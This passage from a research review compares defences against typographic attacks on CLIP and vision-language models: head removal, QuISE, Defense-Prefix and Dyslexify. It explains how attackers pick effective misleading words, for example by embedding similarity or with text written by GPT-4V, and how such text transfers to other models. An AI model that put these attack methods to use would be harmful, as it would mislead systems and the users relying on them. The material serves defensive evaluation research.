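Liu and colleagues tested this by removing text-reading heads from the image encoders of seven LVLMs. Many LVLMs have no class token, so the researchers scored the heads by what each head copies into the first image token, which represents the top left corner of the picture. Vision transformers are known to reuse some patch tokens to store information about the whole image, and Liu and colleagues assumed the first token was one of these. They then set the output of the selected heads to zero for every patch.

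The table gives average accuracy on RIO-Bench's attacked multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Without defence | Heads removed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95% | 63.92% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11% | 71.69% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.98% | 66.11% | 1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24% | 58.47% | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07% | 53.08% | 0.01 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.35% | 46.07% | 1.73 |
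| Gemma3-12B | 48.24% | 49.78% | 1.53 |

The gains are very small next to the 12 to 23 points that the same method gained for CLIP on RTA-100, though the abstract calls them substantial. With the defence, InternVL3.5-14B gave one more correct answer out of almost 9,500. Waseda and colleagues measured 72.4% for the undefended 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, 2.3 points more than Liu and colleagues did. This difference is larger than the gains from the defence. On clean images, head removal changed accuracy by −0.3 to +0.6 points.

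The gains may be small because an LVLM's language model can still read the letters from the patch tokens, whereas CLIP's classifier uses only the class token. The method may also have selected the wrong heads, if the first image token is a poor stand-in for the class token. In the experiment by Waseda and colleagues, training the whole encoder didn't help Qwen2.5-VL, which suggests that even a better selection of heads would gain little, at least in similar models.

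Choosing a larger language model may not help either. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger ones made LVLMs less vulnerable and better at understanding text, but the pattern is less clear on RIO-Bench. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did worse under attack than the 8-billion one, and the larger InternVL3.5 did worse than the smaller. LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.7% with 7 billion parameters and 68.3% with 13 billion.

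### Replacing the text instead of hiding it

Editing the image is still possible with any LVLM, including commercial ones whose internals are inaccessible. But blurring all text would prevent the model from answering questions about it. In *QuISE* (short for "query-irrelevant semantic editing"), Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) propose replacing only the text that might influence the answer, and checking whether the answer depends on what the text says.

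They first tested which changes to an attack word make it harmless, using 600 attacked images and two LVLMs. Average accuracy was 57.1% on the attacked images and 88.9% on the clean originals. Changes to the word's appearance, such as a new font, a slight rotation or a mild blur, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changes that removed or altered the word's meaning raised it to 86.6%. A blur therefore has to be strong enough to make the text illegible, like the one Hufe and colleagues used.

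A second experiment replaced the attack word with words that were either relevant or irrelevant to the question, and either did or didn't fit the picture. For a question about the colour of a cloth, for example, "green" is relevant whether or not anything in the picture is green. Whether a word fitted the picture made a difference of 10 to 12 points when the word was relevant to the question, but very little when it wasn't. Words that were irrelevant to the question and didn't fit the picture worked best, so QuISE uses those.

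For each image and question, QuISE works as follows:

1. The LVLM lists the text it can read in the image, and PaddleOCR finds where each piece is.
2. The LVLM selects the pieces that might influence its answer to the question. If it selects none, its original answer stands.
3. A program erases the selected text and proposes replacements from a fixed list of abstract words. The LVLM checks that they have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
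4. An image editor makes two versions of the image, with a different replacement word in each.
5. The LVLM answers the question for both versions. If the two answers are valid and agree, QuISE adopts them. Otherwise it keeps the original answer.

Suppose the note on the apple says "iPod" and the user asks which fruit the picture shows. If the word is replaced with a different unrelated word in each of two versions of the image, the model should answer "apple" both times, and QuISE adopts that answer. If the user asks what the note says, the model should answer differently for each version, so QuISE returns the answer for the original image, "iPod". QuISE handles both cases without having to decide whether the image has been attacked.

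### What QuISE recovers and what it costs

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked images from three sources: SCAM, in both its photographed and computer-made versions; SceneTAP, which contains text planned to fit naturally into the scene; and SELF, which contains misleading text written by an LVLM. Besides accuracy, they measured the recovery rate and the harm rate. The recovery rate is the share of attack-induced errors that the defence corrects, counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The harm rate is the share of correct answers on attacked images that the defence makes wrong.

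| Model | Attacked accuracy | With QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

A defence that only prompts the model to first look for suspicious text recovered 19 to 29% of the errors and had harm rates of 2.3 to 13%.

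SELF accounts for more than half of the images and about four-fifths of Qwen2.5-VL's additional correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 17.1% to 63.7% on SELF and from 89.7% to 98.6% on the photographed SCAM attacks. GPT-4.1-mini scored 99.1% on those photographs without any defence, so it had almost no room to improve.

The harm rate doesn't cover clean images, where QuISE can do more damage. On 1,000 questions that require reading text in ordinary photographs, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its original score when using QuISE. QuISE can discard a correct reading when the two edited images lead to the same wrong answer, perhaps because the model guesses it from the packaging or the scene. On three sets of clean images that don't require reading, QuISE did not turn any correct answers into wrong ones.

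Lu and colleagues compared different ways of using the edited images with Qwen2.5-VL:

| Rule | Accuracy on attacked images | Recovery rate | Share of reading score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer from one edited image | 79.4% | 76.5% | 40.5% |
| Two edited images must agree (QuISE) | 78.0% | 73.9% | 80.5% |
| Two of three must agree | 79.5% | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| All three must agree | 77.4% | 72.4% | 83.2% |

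Requiring two answers to agree lowered accuracy under attack by 1.4 points but doubled the share of the reading score that was kept. Replacing the text without this check does little to preserve reading. Deleting the selected text kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of the reading score than QuISE, about as bad as a single replacement, although it gave slightly higher accuracy under attack. The replacements are needed because the check compares answers from two images with different text.

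Read-or-ignore training preserved reading better. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on RIO-Bench's clean text questions by only 0.3 points, although these questions come from the same dataset as its training examples. It also adds no running time, whereas QuISE runs the LVLM at least six times for each image it edits, plus programs to find, erase and redraw the text. But training requires access to the model's weights, while QuISE works with models available only through an API, such as GPT-4.1-mini.

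QuISE also relies on the model under attack to detect the misleading text and judge that it matters. If the model or PaddleOCR misses the word, the original answer stands and the attack still succeeds. Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on existing collections of attacks, none of which were designed to exploit this dependence.

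## The methods compared at similar cost in clean accuracy (2023–2026)

Researchers have usually tested defences on different models, answer lists and images, so the published gains aren't directly comparable. Four papers test several defences on the same CLIP models. Their results favour removing attention heads over Defense-Prefix on larger models, but many of the other rankings change with the test set or when someone repeats the experiment.

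### A limit on the loss

A fair comparison looks for the defence $D$ with the highest attacked accuracy among those that stay within the accuracy budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_D\; A_{\text{attacked}}(D) \quad\text{subject to}\quad A_{\text{clean}}(\text{none}) - A_{\text{clean}}(D) \le \varepsilon$$

Liu and colleagues define the goal as finding the smallest set of heads whose removal keeps the error on attacked images below one limit and the error on clean images below another. In practice, they choose heads using a cut-off on the scores, which doesn't enforce either limit. Dyslexify's search does check the clean-image limit at every step.

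Almost every method has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, such as $\alpha$ in PAINT, $\lambda$ in Defense-Prefix and the cut-off $z$ in the method of Liu and colleagues. Ideally, researchers would adjust these settings until all methods lost the same amount of clean accuracy. Published comparisons mostly run each method at one setting, so the losses are similar at best.

### Four options on one small model

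Azuma and Matsui compared Defense-Prefix with the projection and PAINT on ViT-B/32. The last column, calculated from their results, counts every photograph equally:

| Defence | Clean, ten datasets | Printed words, ten datasets | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | RTA-100 | All 1,281 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55% | 34.59% | 43.27% | 50.00% | 47.20% | 46.9% |
| Projection | 49.50% | 37.44% | 77.78% | 55.45% | 57.60% | 60.1% |
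| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 53.22% | 58.18% | 53.60% | 53.9% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 71.93% | 63.64% | 58.00% | 60.3% |

Only Defense-Prefix keeps the loss in clean accuracy within one point. If a loss of two points is acceptable, PAINT also qualifies and works better against printed words, though Defense-Prefix still does better on photographs. The projection lowers clean accuracy by 12 points and leads only on Disentangling. Over all the photographs, it gets three fewer right than Defense-Prefix.

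The choice between PAINT and Defense-Prefix also depends on how common attacks are. Compared with Defense-Prefix, PAINT loses 1.28 points more on clean pictures but gains 5.73 points more on pictures with printed words, so it gives more correct answers overall if at least 18% of the pictures carry such words. On photographed attacks, PAINT is less accurate than Defense-Prefix, as it is on clean pictures. Azuma and Matsui, who proposed Defense-Prefix, conclude that it is more robust to changes in the appearance of text. They trained both methods on the same printed ImageNet-100 attacks, and retraining a whole encoder, as PAINT does, may allow more specialisation in printed fonts than training a single vector.

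The test probably understates what PAINT can do. Azuma and Matsui used only one value of $\alpha$, 0.35. Most of PAINT's gain tends to come early in the interpolation, so a value near 0.2 might have met the one-point limit and kept much of the robustness. PAINT also works better on larger transformers, and ViT-B/32 is the smallest that OpenAI released.

### Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify on ViT-L

Hufe and colleagues trained a Defense-Prefix token for OpenCLIP's ViT-L and compared it with Dyslexify:

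| Test | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.40% | 62.20% | 71.00% |
| Disentangling | 50.56% | 82.78% | 60.56% |
| PAINT photographs | 61.81% | 71.82% | 76.36% |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.76% | 81.70% | 79.52% |
| Food-101, clean | 90.48% | 89.83% | 89.31% |
| Aircraft, clean | 36.36% | 32.94% | 34.62% |

Dyslexify leads on two of the three attack collections, but the overall leader depends on how the results are averaged. Defense-Prefix leads by 72.3% to 69.3% if each collection counts equally, while Dyslexify leads by 70.0% to 65.9% if each photograph does, because RTA-100 contains 1,000 of the 1,290 photographs. RTA-100 also covers 100 categories, compared with about 20 objects in Disentangling, so its result is the better guide to how a defence will do on new objects.

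### Averages over five models

Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to all five OpenCLIP models and added their own method, which removes heads according to their text attribution scores. The table shows averages over the models:

| Defence | Clean, ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
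| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun with less data | 81.3% | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – |
| Text attribution | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |

All the defended models average between 81.0% and 81.4% on clean pictures, so they lose similar amounts of clean accuracy. Text attribution has the highest average in every attack column. Liu and colleagues report that it leads their own rerun of Dyslexify by 6.1 points. On the three photograph collections, it leads the rerun by 6.8 points but the published Dyslexify results by only 4.6.

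On ViT-L, text attribution does not score highest on any of the photograph collections, an exception that is not visible in the average. The published Dyslexify scores 71.0% on RTA-100 and 76.4% on the PAINT photographs, compared with 68.9% on both for text attribution. On Disentangling, Defense-Prefix scores 77.2% and text attribution scores 68.3%.

The same group's later paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, has a similar table, but its rows don't all describe the same pictures. For Disentangling, the scores of undefended CLIP and the paper's own methods fit the set of 160 attacked pictures, but those of Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify fit the earlier set of 180, with its 20 extra photographs that appear to have no false label. If the defended models classify all 20 of these easy pictures correctly, we can subtract them:

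| Defence | Disentangling, as published | Estimate for the 160 attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Dyslexify, second rerun | 63.7% | 59% |
| Defense-Prefix | 67.8% | 64% |
| Text attribution with a transcoder | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Clarity Score | 82.4% | 82.4% |

The same subtraction changes the earlier paper's 78.7% for text attribution to 76.0%, within 0.2 points of the later paper's 75.8%, which supports the explanation. The mismatch therefore puts the paper's own methods at a disadvantage. The PAINT columns have a similar problem, since some rows use 110 pictures and others apparently use 103. There is no obvious way to correct for the missing seven.

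The later paper also plots clean accuracy against average accuracy on the three photograph collections and marks the Pareto frontier, the results that no other result beats on both measures. Seven of the eight points on the frontier belong to the paper's own methods, but these had more chances to reach it because the plot includes four versions of them and only one each of Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify. Defense-Prefix and the gated version of the Clarity Score method can be compared more directly, since both average 81.4% on clean pictures. The gated version averages 71.0% on the photograph collections, compared with 66.4% for Defense-Prefix, even before any correction for the easy pictures.

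### Which leads could be chance

A test collection is a sample of all the attack photographs that someone could have taken. For a model that classifies a share $p$ of $n$ pictures correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 8.6 points for the 110 PAINT photographs, 6.7 points for 180 pictures from Disentangling, and 2.8 points for RTA-100. If two methods had been tested on separate samples of these sizes, the margin for the difference between them would be 1.4 times as large, or about 12, 9 and 4 points.

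The methods are tested on the same photographs, however, so only the photographs that exactly one method gets right are evidence of which is better. If the methods are equally good, each of these photographs is as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that five out of five favour the same method is then 6%, and for six out of six it is 3%. A lead of five pictures (4.5 points) on the PAINT photographs therefore cannot pass the usual 5% significance test, even if the methods agree on all the others.

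Dyslexify beats Defense-Prefix by exactly five pictures on these photographs with ViT-L. It wins by 88 pictures on RTA-100 and loses by 40 on Disentangling. The leads of 88 and 40 would pass the test even if the methods disagreed on as many pictures as their scores allow, so the opposite results are unlikely to come only from chance in the choice of photographs. But the test treats the photographs as independent, and Disentangling shows each object about nine times. A method that cannot recognise one object may get every picture of it wrong, so the real uncertainty there is larger than calculated.

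*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* reports paired intervals for its own methods, calculated by measuring each gain on 10,000 random samples of the pictures, drawn with replacement. For ViT-H with the Clarity Score, the gain was 21.8 points on RTA-100 (95% interval 19.0 to 24.6) and 25.5 points on the PAINT photographs (16.4 to 34.5). Pairing reduced the margin of error on the PAINT photographs from about 12 points to 9. After correction for multiple comparisons, 19 of the 20 gains remained significant, the exception being ViT-L on the PAINT photographs.

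These intervals compare a defended model with an undefended one, so they leave little doubt that head removal works but don't show that it beats another defence. Averaging over five models helps less than it may seem to, because all five classify the same photographs and an unusual one can affect every result.

### What changes when someone repeats the experiment

Sampling error covers only the choice of pictures. A defence can also come out differently when someone trains it again or repeats the search for heads. Dyslexify has three sets of results for the same five models: the published ones and one from each of the two later papers. The table gives the lowest and highest of the three next to the results that Liu and colleagues report for the other methods:

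| Model | RTA-100: Defense-Prefix | RTA-100: Dyslexify | RTA-100: text attribution | Disentangling: Defense-Prefix | Disentangling: Dyslexify | Disentangling: text attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 65.6% | 67.9–68.3% | 68.7% | 84.4% | 83.9–85.0% | 88.3% |
| ViT-L | 62.9% | 66.6–71.0% | 68.9% | 77.2% | 60.6–68.9% | 68.3% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 66.1–68.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% | 53.9–72.2% | 82.2% |
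| ViT-G | 58.1% | 59.9–67.0% | 68.8% | 60.0% | 64.4–75.6% | 81.7% |
| ViT-bigG | 67.8% | 67.5–72.9% | 75.7% | 50.0% | 55.6–68.3% | 72.8% |

On Disentangling with ViT-H, Dyslexify beats Defense-Prefix by five points in the published results but loses by 13 in both reruns. The reruns used less data for the search, which may explain that change but not why the two reruns, both from the same group, differ from each other. ViT-G scored 75.6% on Disentangling in the earlier rerun paper and 64.4% in the later one, a difference of 20 photographs. ViT-L's results also changed, while the other three models' scores on the attack photographs stayed the same. The later paper doesn't explain the changes. One of its captions says the Dyslexify results come from released evaluation files, but its appendix says they come from a new run of the official code.

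Results for Defense-Prefix also vary between studies. On Disentangling with ViT-L, Hufe and colleagues measured 82.8% accuracy and Liu and colleagues measured 77.2%. Hufe and colleagues also found that the token raised clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 1.9 points, while Liu and colleagues found a 0.2-point drop.

The results on RTA-100 are steadier. Text attribution beats Defense-Prefix on all five models, by 3 to 13 points, and beats the best Dyslexify result on every model except ViT-L. Its lead over Dyslexify is large only for ViT-H, at nearly 8 points. For ViT-B, the lead is four photographs out of 1,000. Dyslexify beats Defense-Prefix in all three sets of results for four of the models, but in only one of the three for ViT-bigG. There is therefore fairly good evidence that removing heads works better than adding a token on OpenCLIP models, but weaker evidence that one way of choosing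 the heads is better than another.

ViT-L was an unusual model for comparing Defense-Prefix with Dyslexify, because it is the only one of the five in the table where Defense-Prefix clearly beats the published Dyslexify result on Disentangling. On ViT-G and ViT-bigG, the Defense-Prefix token raises accuracy on Disentangling by less than two points over the undefended model.

### What the clean-accuracy figure leaves out

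Azuma and Matsui trained Defense-Prefix on ImageNet-100, and Hufe and colleagues searched for Dyslexify's heads there. If researchers then measure the clean loss on the same classes, they measure it where the method has already worked to keep it small. The change in clean accuracy on other datasets, calculated from the two papers, is worse for every method:

| Defence and model | Change on ImageNet or ImageNet-100 | Average change on other datasets |
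|---|---|---|
| Projection, ViT-B/32 | −7.64 points | −12.54 points (nine datasets) |
| PAINT, ViT-B/32 | −0.20 | −2.11 (nine) |
| Defense-Prefix, ViT-B/32 | +0.46 | −0.76 (nine) |
| Defense-Prefix, ViT-L | +1.94 | −2.04 (two) |
| Dyslexify, ViT-L | −0.24 | −1.46 (two) |

On ImageNet, every row except the projection shows a loss of at most one point. On the other datasets, only Defense-Prefix on ViT-B/32 stays within that limit. Hufe and colleagues suspect that the trained token also learns features that help classify ImageNet-100, which would explain both its gain there and its 3.4-point loss on aircraft. Their own method has a milder form of the same problem on ViT-L, but on the other four models it lost no more than one point on either food or aircraft.

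This table leaves out text attribution and the Clarity Score because the two papers that propose them report CLIP's clean accuracy only on ImageNet-100. The scoring images also came from ImageNet. These methods optimise accuracy on those images less directly than the others do, so they may carry over better to other subjects, but that is a guess until someone tests them on food, aircraft or satellite pictures.

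Even on ImageNet-100, the figures are too imprecise to separate methods near the limit. For ViT-B with text attribution, the later paper reports a loss of 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 0.1. The calculated loss also depends on which undefended score is used. For ViT-G, Hufe and colleagues measured 83.2% undefended and 82.6% with Dyslexify, a loss of 0.7 points before rounding, which is within the limit. Liu and colleagues compared the same 82.6% with their own undefended score of 83.8% and reported a loss of 1.2 points, which exceeds the limit.

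A larger problem is that ImageNet-100 hardly tests reading. Blurring the text in its pictures barely changes the score, so a defence that leaves the model unable to read will hardly lower it.

Dyslexify raises ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 0.64 points and lowers its accuracy on cropped words by 30.5 points. In a collection that mixes these two kinds of picture, overall accuracy falls by more than one point once about 5% of the pictures depend on reading. A shop that sorts photographs of packaged food could easily exceed that share, while a clinic that sorts pictures of skin probably would not.

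Of these four papers, only the one by Hufe and colleagues measures how much reading ability a model loses. The others could therefore rank a method first because it removes more of that ability, and their clean accuracy figures would not show the loss. A fairer comparison would limit accuracy loss separately for ordinary objects, specialised subjects outside the tuning data, and reading.

### Methods without a common test

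PAINT and the projection appear only in the 2023 comparison on ViT-B/32. None of the three later papers tests either of them on the OpenCLIP models, so there is no direct evidence of how PAINT compares with head removal on a large transformer, where PAINT should work best. Suppressing autoencoder features has been compared with Defense-Prefix, also on ViT-B/32, but not with head removal. None of the four papers tests blurring on the photograph collections or includes a model trained on filtered data. Filtering would be difficult to compare because it produces a different model with its own clean accuracy rather than a defended copy of an existing one.

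Defense-Prefix appears in all four papers, but it is not a reliable common baseline for filling these gaps because its strength varies between models. On Disentangling, its gain over the undefended model ranges from 32 points for ViT-B to less than 2 for ViT-bigG, so a method that beats it on one model may not beat it on another. If PAINT does worse than Defense-Prefix on photographs in one paper and head removal does better in another, it does not follow that head removal beats PAINT.

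## Attacks that adapt to the defence (2024–2026)

Researchers usually test typographic defences with text that wasn't chosen to defeat them. A real attacker may know which defence is in use and mount an adaptive attack, designing or searching for text that still fools the defended model. There are no known adaptive tests of the defences described so far, so their published accuracy holds only for attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

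### Lessons from attacks on pixels

Research on adversarial examples, images with small pixel changes that make a classifier fail, had the same problem earlier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how stronger attacks quickly broke defences that had been tested only against fixed, fairly weak ones. The share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

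Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the original papers included an adaptive test, yet the researchers got around all thirteen defences. For most, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model. The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but each targeted the part its target defence depended on. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. A fixed collection of attack images, however large, therefore cannot replace adaptive testing.

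The usual attack on pixels follows the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. Some defences deprive the attacker of a useful gradient but leave the model vulnerable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference did this, and they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One of their techniques runs the defence unchanged but, when calculating the gradient, replaces the step that has no derivative with a similar one that does.

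These results may not fully carry over to typographic attacks. An attack on pixels can change each pixel separately, whereas a typographic attack has to consist of writing, so the attacker has fewer options. An adaptive attacker might therefore gain less against Dyslexify than against those thirteen defences, but how much less would have to be tested.

### Four levels of test

Tests of typographic defences can be sorted by what the attacker knows and can do:

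- **Fixed text:** The tester uses a standard photograph collection or a simple rule, such as printing a random wrong class name.
- **New styles:** The text looks or reads differently from that in the standard tests, but nobody chose it with the defence in mind.
- **Query access:** The attacker submits images to the defended model, sees its answers or scores, and keeps the text that works best.
- **Full access:** The attacker also knows the model's weights and how the defence works, and can calculate gradients.

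The categories of fixed text and new styles overlap. Several defences built with printed words also work on handwritten labels, which are already a change of style. The table lists handwritten datasets under fixed text because they are the standard tests. Researchers have not agreed on a minimum score, so a defence passes a level here if it raised accuracy under attack.

| Highest level passed | Defences | Tests |
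|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | PAINT, projection, filtered training data, autoencoder features, blurring, LIVE, read-or-ignore training (for LVLMs) | Printed words, handwritten labels or both |
| New styles | Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify, head removal by text attribution or Clarity Score, QuISE (for LVLMs) | Generated signs and lettering, text planned to fit the scene, text written by an LVLM |
| Query access | None found | – |
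| Full access | None found | – |

Nobody seems to have tried a harder test on most of the defences in the top row, so being listed there does not mean that a defence failed one. Some of the fixed tests, such as Apple's test of filtered training data, use harder words than others. But the Apple researchers chose those words from the mistakes of OpenAI's model, so other words may fool the filtered model more often.

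*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* discusses adaptive attacks in an appendix and describes its head removal as "a static defense against a static attack family". That description also fits the other defences in the table.

Lu and colleagues provide the broadest test of new styles on CLIP. To have something to compare QuISE with, they ran Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify on their own attack images. The scores without a defence are calculated from the gains they report:

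| Attack text | Defense-Prefix, OpenAI ViT-B/32 | Dyslexify, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SCAM, handwritten | 66.3% → 79.3% | 70.2% → 89.0% |
| SCAM, printed digitally | 42.9% → 63.1% | 53.1% → 83.8% |
| SceneTAP, planned to fit the scene | 44.0% → 58.8% | 40.5% → 55.2% |
| SELF, written by an LVLM | 32.3% → 47.0% | 23.9% → 57.2% |

Both defences help against all four kinds of text, not only tags and sticky notes. But the model with Dyslexify scores 89% on handwritten notes and only 55 to 57% on the last two kinds. The pictures and questions also differ, so the text may not explain the whole gap. Overall, Dyslexify corrected 57.9% of the errors the attacks caused and Defense-Prefix corrected 39.3%. The two ran on different models, so these figures don't show which is better.

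Dyslexify's results also vary with the subject. Hufe and colleagues printed wrong names on pictures of aeroplanes, as they had on ImageNet-100, and tested the same circuits. By their figures, the defence recovered between 17% (ViT-G) and 64% (ViT-bigG) of the accuracy lost on aeroplanes, compared with 60 to 73% on ImageNet-100. ViT-G's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 24.2% under attack, and the defence raised it only to 27.7%. The letters may have covered details that distinguish one aeroplane from another. Many aircraft names also consist largely of digits, and the removed heads may respond less strongly to digits than to ordinary words.

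### Is an adaptive test feasible?

Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks are the standard way to evaluate a defence, citing the work on the thirteen defences. They say such a test is not feasible for Dyslexify because typographic attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot directly optimise them against the defence.

An attacker can try different words and keep the one that works best, and can do the same with size, position, colour and lettering. Goh and colleagues found some of their words this way in 2021. The attacker can't improve a word in small steps by following a gradient, as with the brightness of a pixel, because there is no word halfway between "mug" and "desk".

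Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) ran a larger search in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*. They tested each of 579 words on 30,940 pictures, almost 18 million attacked pictures in total, using a graphics card with 20 gigabytes of memory. Testing all 99 wrong class names on each of the 5,000 ImageNet-100 validation pictures, in nine positions and four sizes, would take about the same number of attacked pictures. That search would need about as much computation with Dyslexify as without it.

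Tramèr and colleagues recommend this kind of approach when gradients are of little use. They found that attacks using only the model's scores, or only its final answers, sometimes worked when the attacker's objective was hard to differentiate. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences they tested, keeps only the largest values in each layer. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, but they still broke the defence.

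Dyslexify also does not prevent an attacker from calculating gradients, because the network remains differentiable after the attention heads are removed. An attacker with full access to the model could calculate how the scores change with a word's colour or contrast, and choose the word itself by trial and error.

Hufe and colleagues write that attackers might strengthen typographic attacks by crafting images that increase how much the circuit's heads attend to them. This is in tension with the claim that nobody can adapt such attacks, although the danger mainly concerns undefended models. In a model with Dyslexify, those heads no longer write to the class token, so an adaptive attacker would have to exploit the remaining heads.

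The harder problem is deciding which attacks to allow. Research on adversarial examples limits how far the pixels may change, but there is no agreed limit for added text. Without one, the strongest attack found may be text that covers the object, and a wrong answer is then little evidence that the model read the text. Researchers can solve this by setting rules for the test, even without a gradient.

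### The same scenes with and without text

A search can find stronger attacks only if the choice of text affects how well an attack works. Most of the evidence that it does comes from undefended models.

SCAM, a dataset by Westerhoff and colleagues, allows close comparisons because it has three versions of every scene. The original photograph shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. In the second version, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note. In the third, they put the same word back in a computer font that matches the ink colour. The dataset has 660 objects and 206 words, compared with 100 of each in RTA-100. The researchers tested 99 CLIP-like models, which had to choose between the object and the written word.

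Handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 points on average, and the computer font lowered it by 36. The two attacks mostly worked on the same pictures. Among models that scored above 90% on the scenes without text, handwriting misled the average model on 359 pictures, and the computer font misled it on 341 of these and another 154. Text in a computer font is therefore a reasonable and somewhat stricter substitute for photographed handwriting when testing undefended CLIP. This makes adaptive searches easier, because a program can generate thousands of variations without anyone having to photograph them. It is unknown whether the substitute works as well for defended models.

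The design of the image encoder also matters. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6% on the handwritten attacks and its ResNets 35.8%, both worse than guessing. In another comparison of models trained on the same data, SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and CLIP transformers 69.0%.

Westerhoff and colleagues also conclude that smaller patches generally make a transformer more vulnerable. The clearest evidence comes from two models trained on LAION-2B that differ mainly in patch size. Accuracy under attack was 74.7% for ViT-B/32 and 69.2% for ViT-B/16, which has the smaller patches. The larger models in the comparison fit the pattern less well, since ViT-bigG has even smaller patches than ViT-B/16 but scored 70.9%. Across all 99 models, parameter count had no noticeable relation to accuracy under attack.

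Training data made a larger difference. Versions of ViT-B/16 trained on different datasets scored between 68.4% and 91.8%. One trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%, while one trained on image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had selected from that collection scored 71.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that such filtering favours images containing text that their captions repeat. The 23-point range across datasets is as large as the gain from many defences, so a high score under attack may be due more to the original model than to the defence.

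Attackers can also easily make their text more effective by using a larger label. Accuracy fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture, so a dataset with small tags can't show how a defence copes with larger ones.

### Words that suit the picture

Wang and colleagues ran their search on an undefended OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, using only pictures that the model had classified correctly. They printed each word eight times, as Goh and colleagues had done. Some words made the model name the written class in fewer than 5% of pictures, others in more than 20%. Pictures that the model had classified with high confidence were harder to attack.

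They then compared ways of assigning 579 words to 579 pictures, using each word only once because someone checking the images might become suspicious of repeated words. Choosing words whose CLIP embeddings were close to the picture's increased the success rate by 21% over random choice. Giving the words with the highest average success to the most difficult pictures worked about as well as random choice. When each word can be used only once, its similarity to the picture therefore matters more than its average success. For example, "ballplayer" worked well on a picture of a baseball.

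The method needs CLIP's embeddings but no gradients. Repeating it with a defended model's embeddings would be an adaptive test of whether the defence removes the advantage of well-chosen words or only protects against badly chosen ones.

Wang and colleagues used CLIP to choose words for the attack, then tested them on InstructBLIP, an LVLM with a similar image encoder. Random words lowered its accuracy from 62% to 49%, and the chosen words lowered it from 63% to 39%. An attacker without access to a model may therefore be able to prepare text using a similar one.

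Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, had models suggest the misleading text themselves. They tested four LVLMs on pictures of pets, cars, flowers, aeroplanes and food, and placed the text in white margins so that it didn't cover anything:

| Added text | Average accuracy of four LVLMs | Accuracy of GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
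| None | 52.9% | 72.7% |
| Random wrong class | 36.4% | 66.0% |
| Similar class, chosen with a CLIP image encoder | 25.9% | 38.9% |
| Wrong class with a supporting description, written by GPT-4V | 19.7% | 31.8% |

GPT-4V loses less than 7 points when the attack uses random words, but 41 points with the strongest text. The description has to match the image, at least for GPT-4V, since one written for another image had almost the same effect as none. These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current LVLMs. The comparison still shows that a test with random words can badly underestimate an attack.

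*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) studied a different attack on LVLMs, in which the image contains written instructions to do something harmful. Across font sizes, the attack succeeded more often when the image's embedding was closer to its text's embedding, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.93.

### What an adequate test would measure

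Published tests report the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly with one text each. An adaptive test would ask whether *any* permitted text misleads the model on a given picture. If $x_i \oplus t$ is picture $i$ with text $t$ added, $y_i$ is the object it shows and $f$ is the defended model, the two measures are

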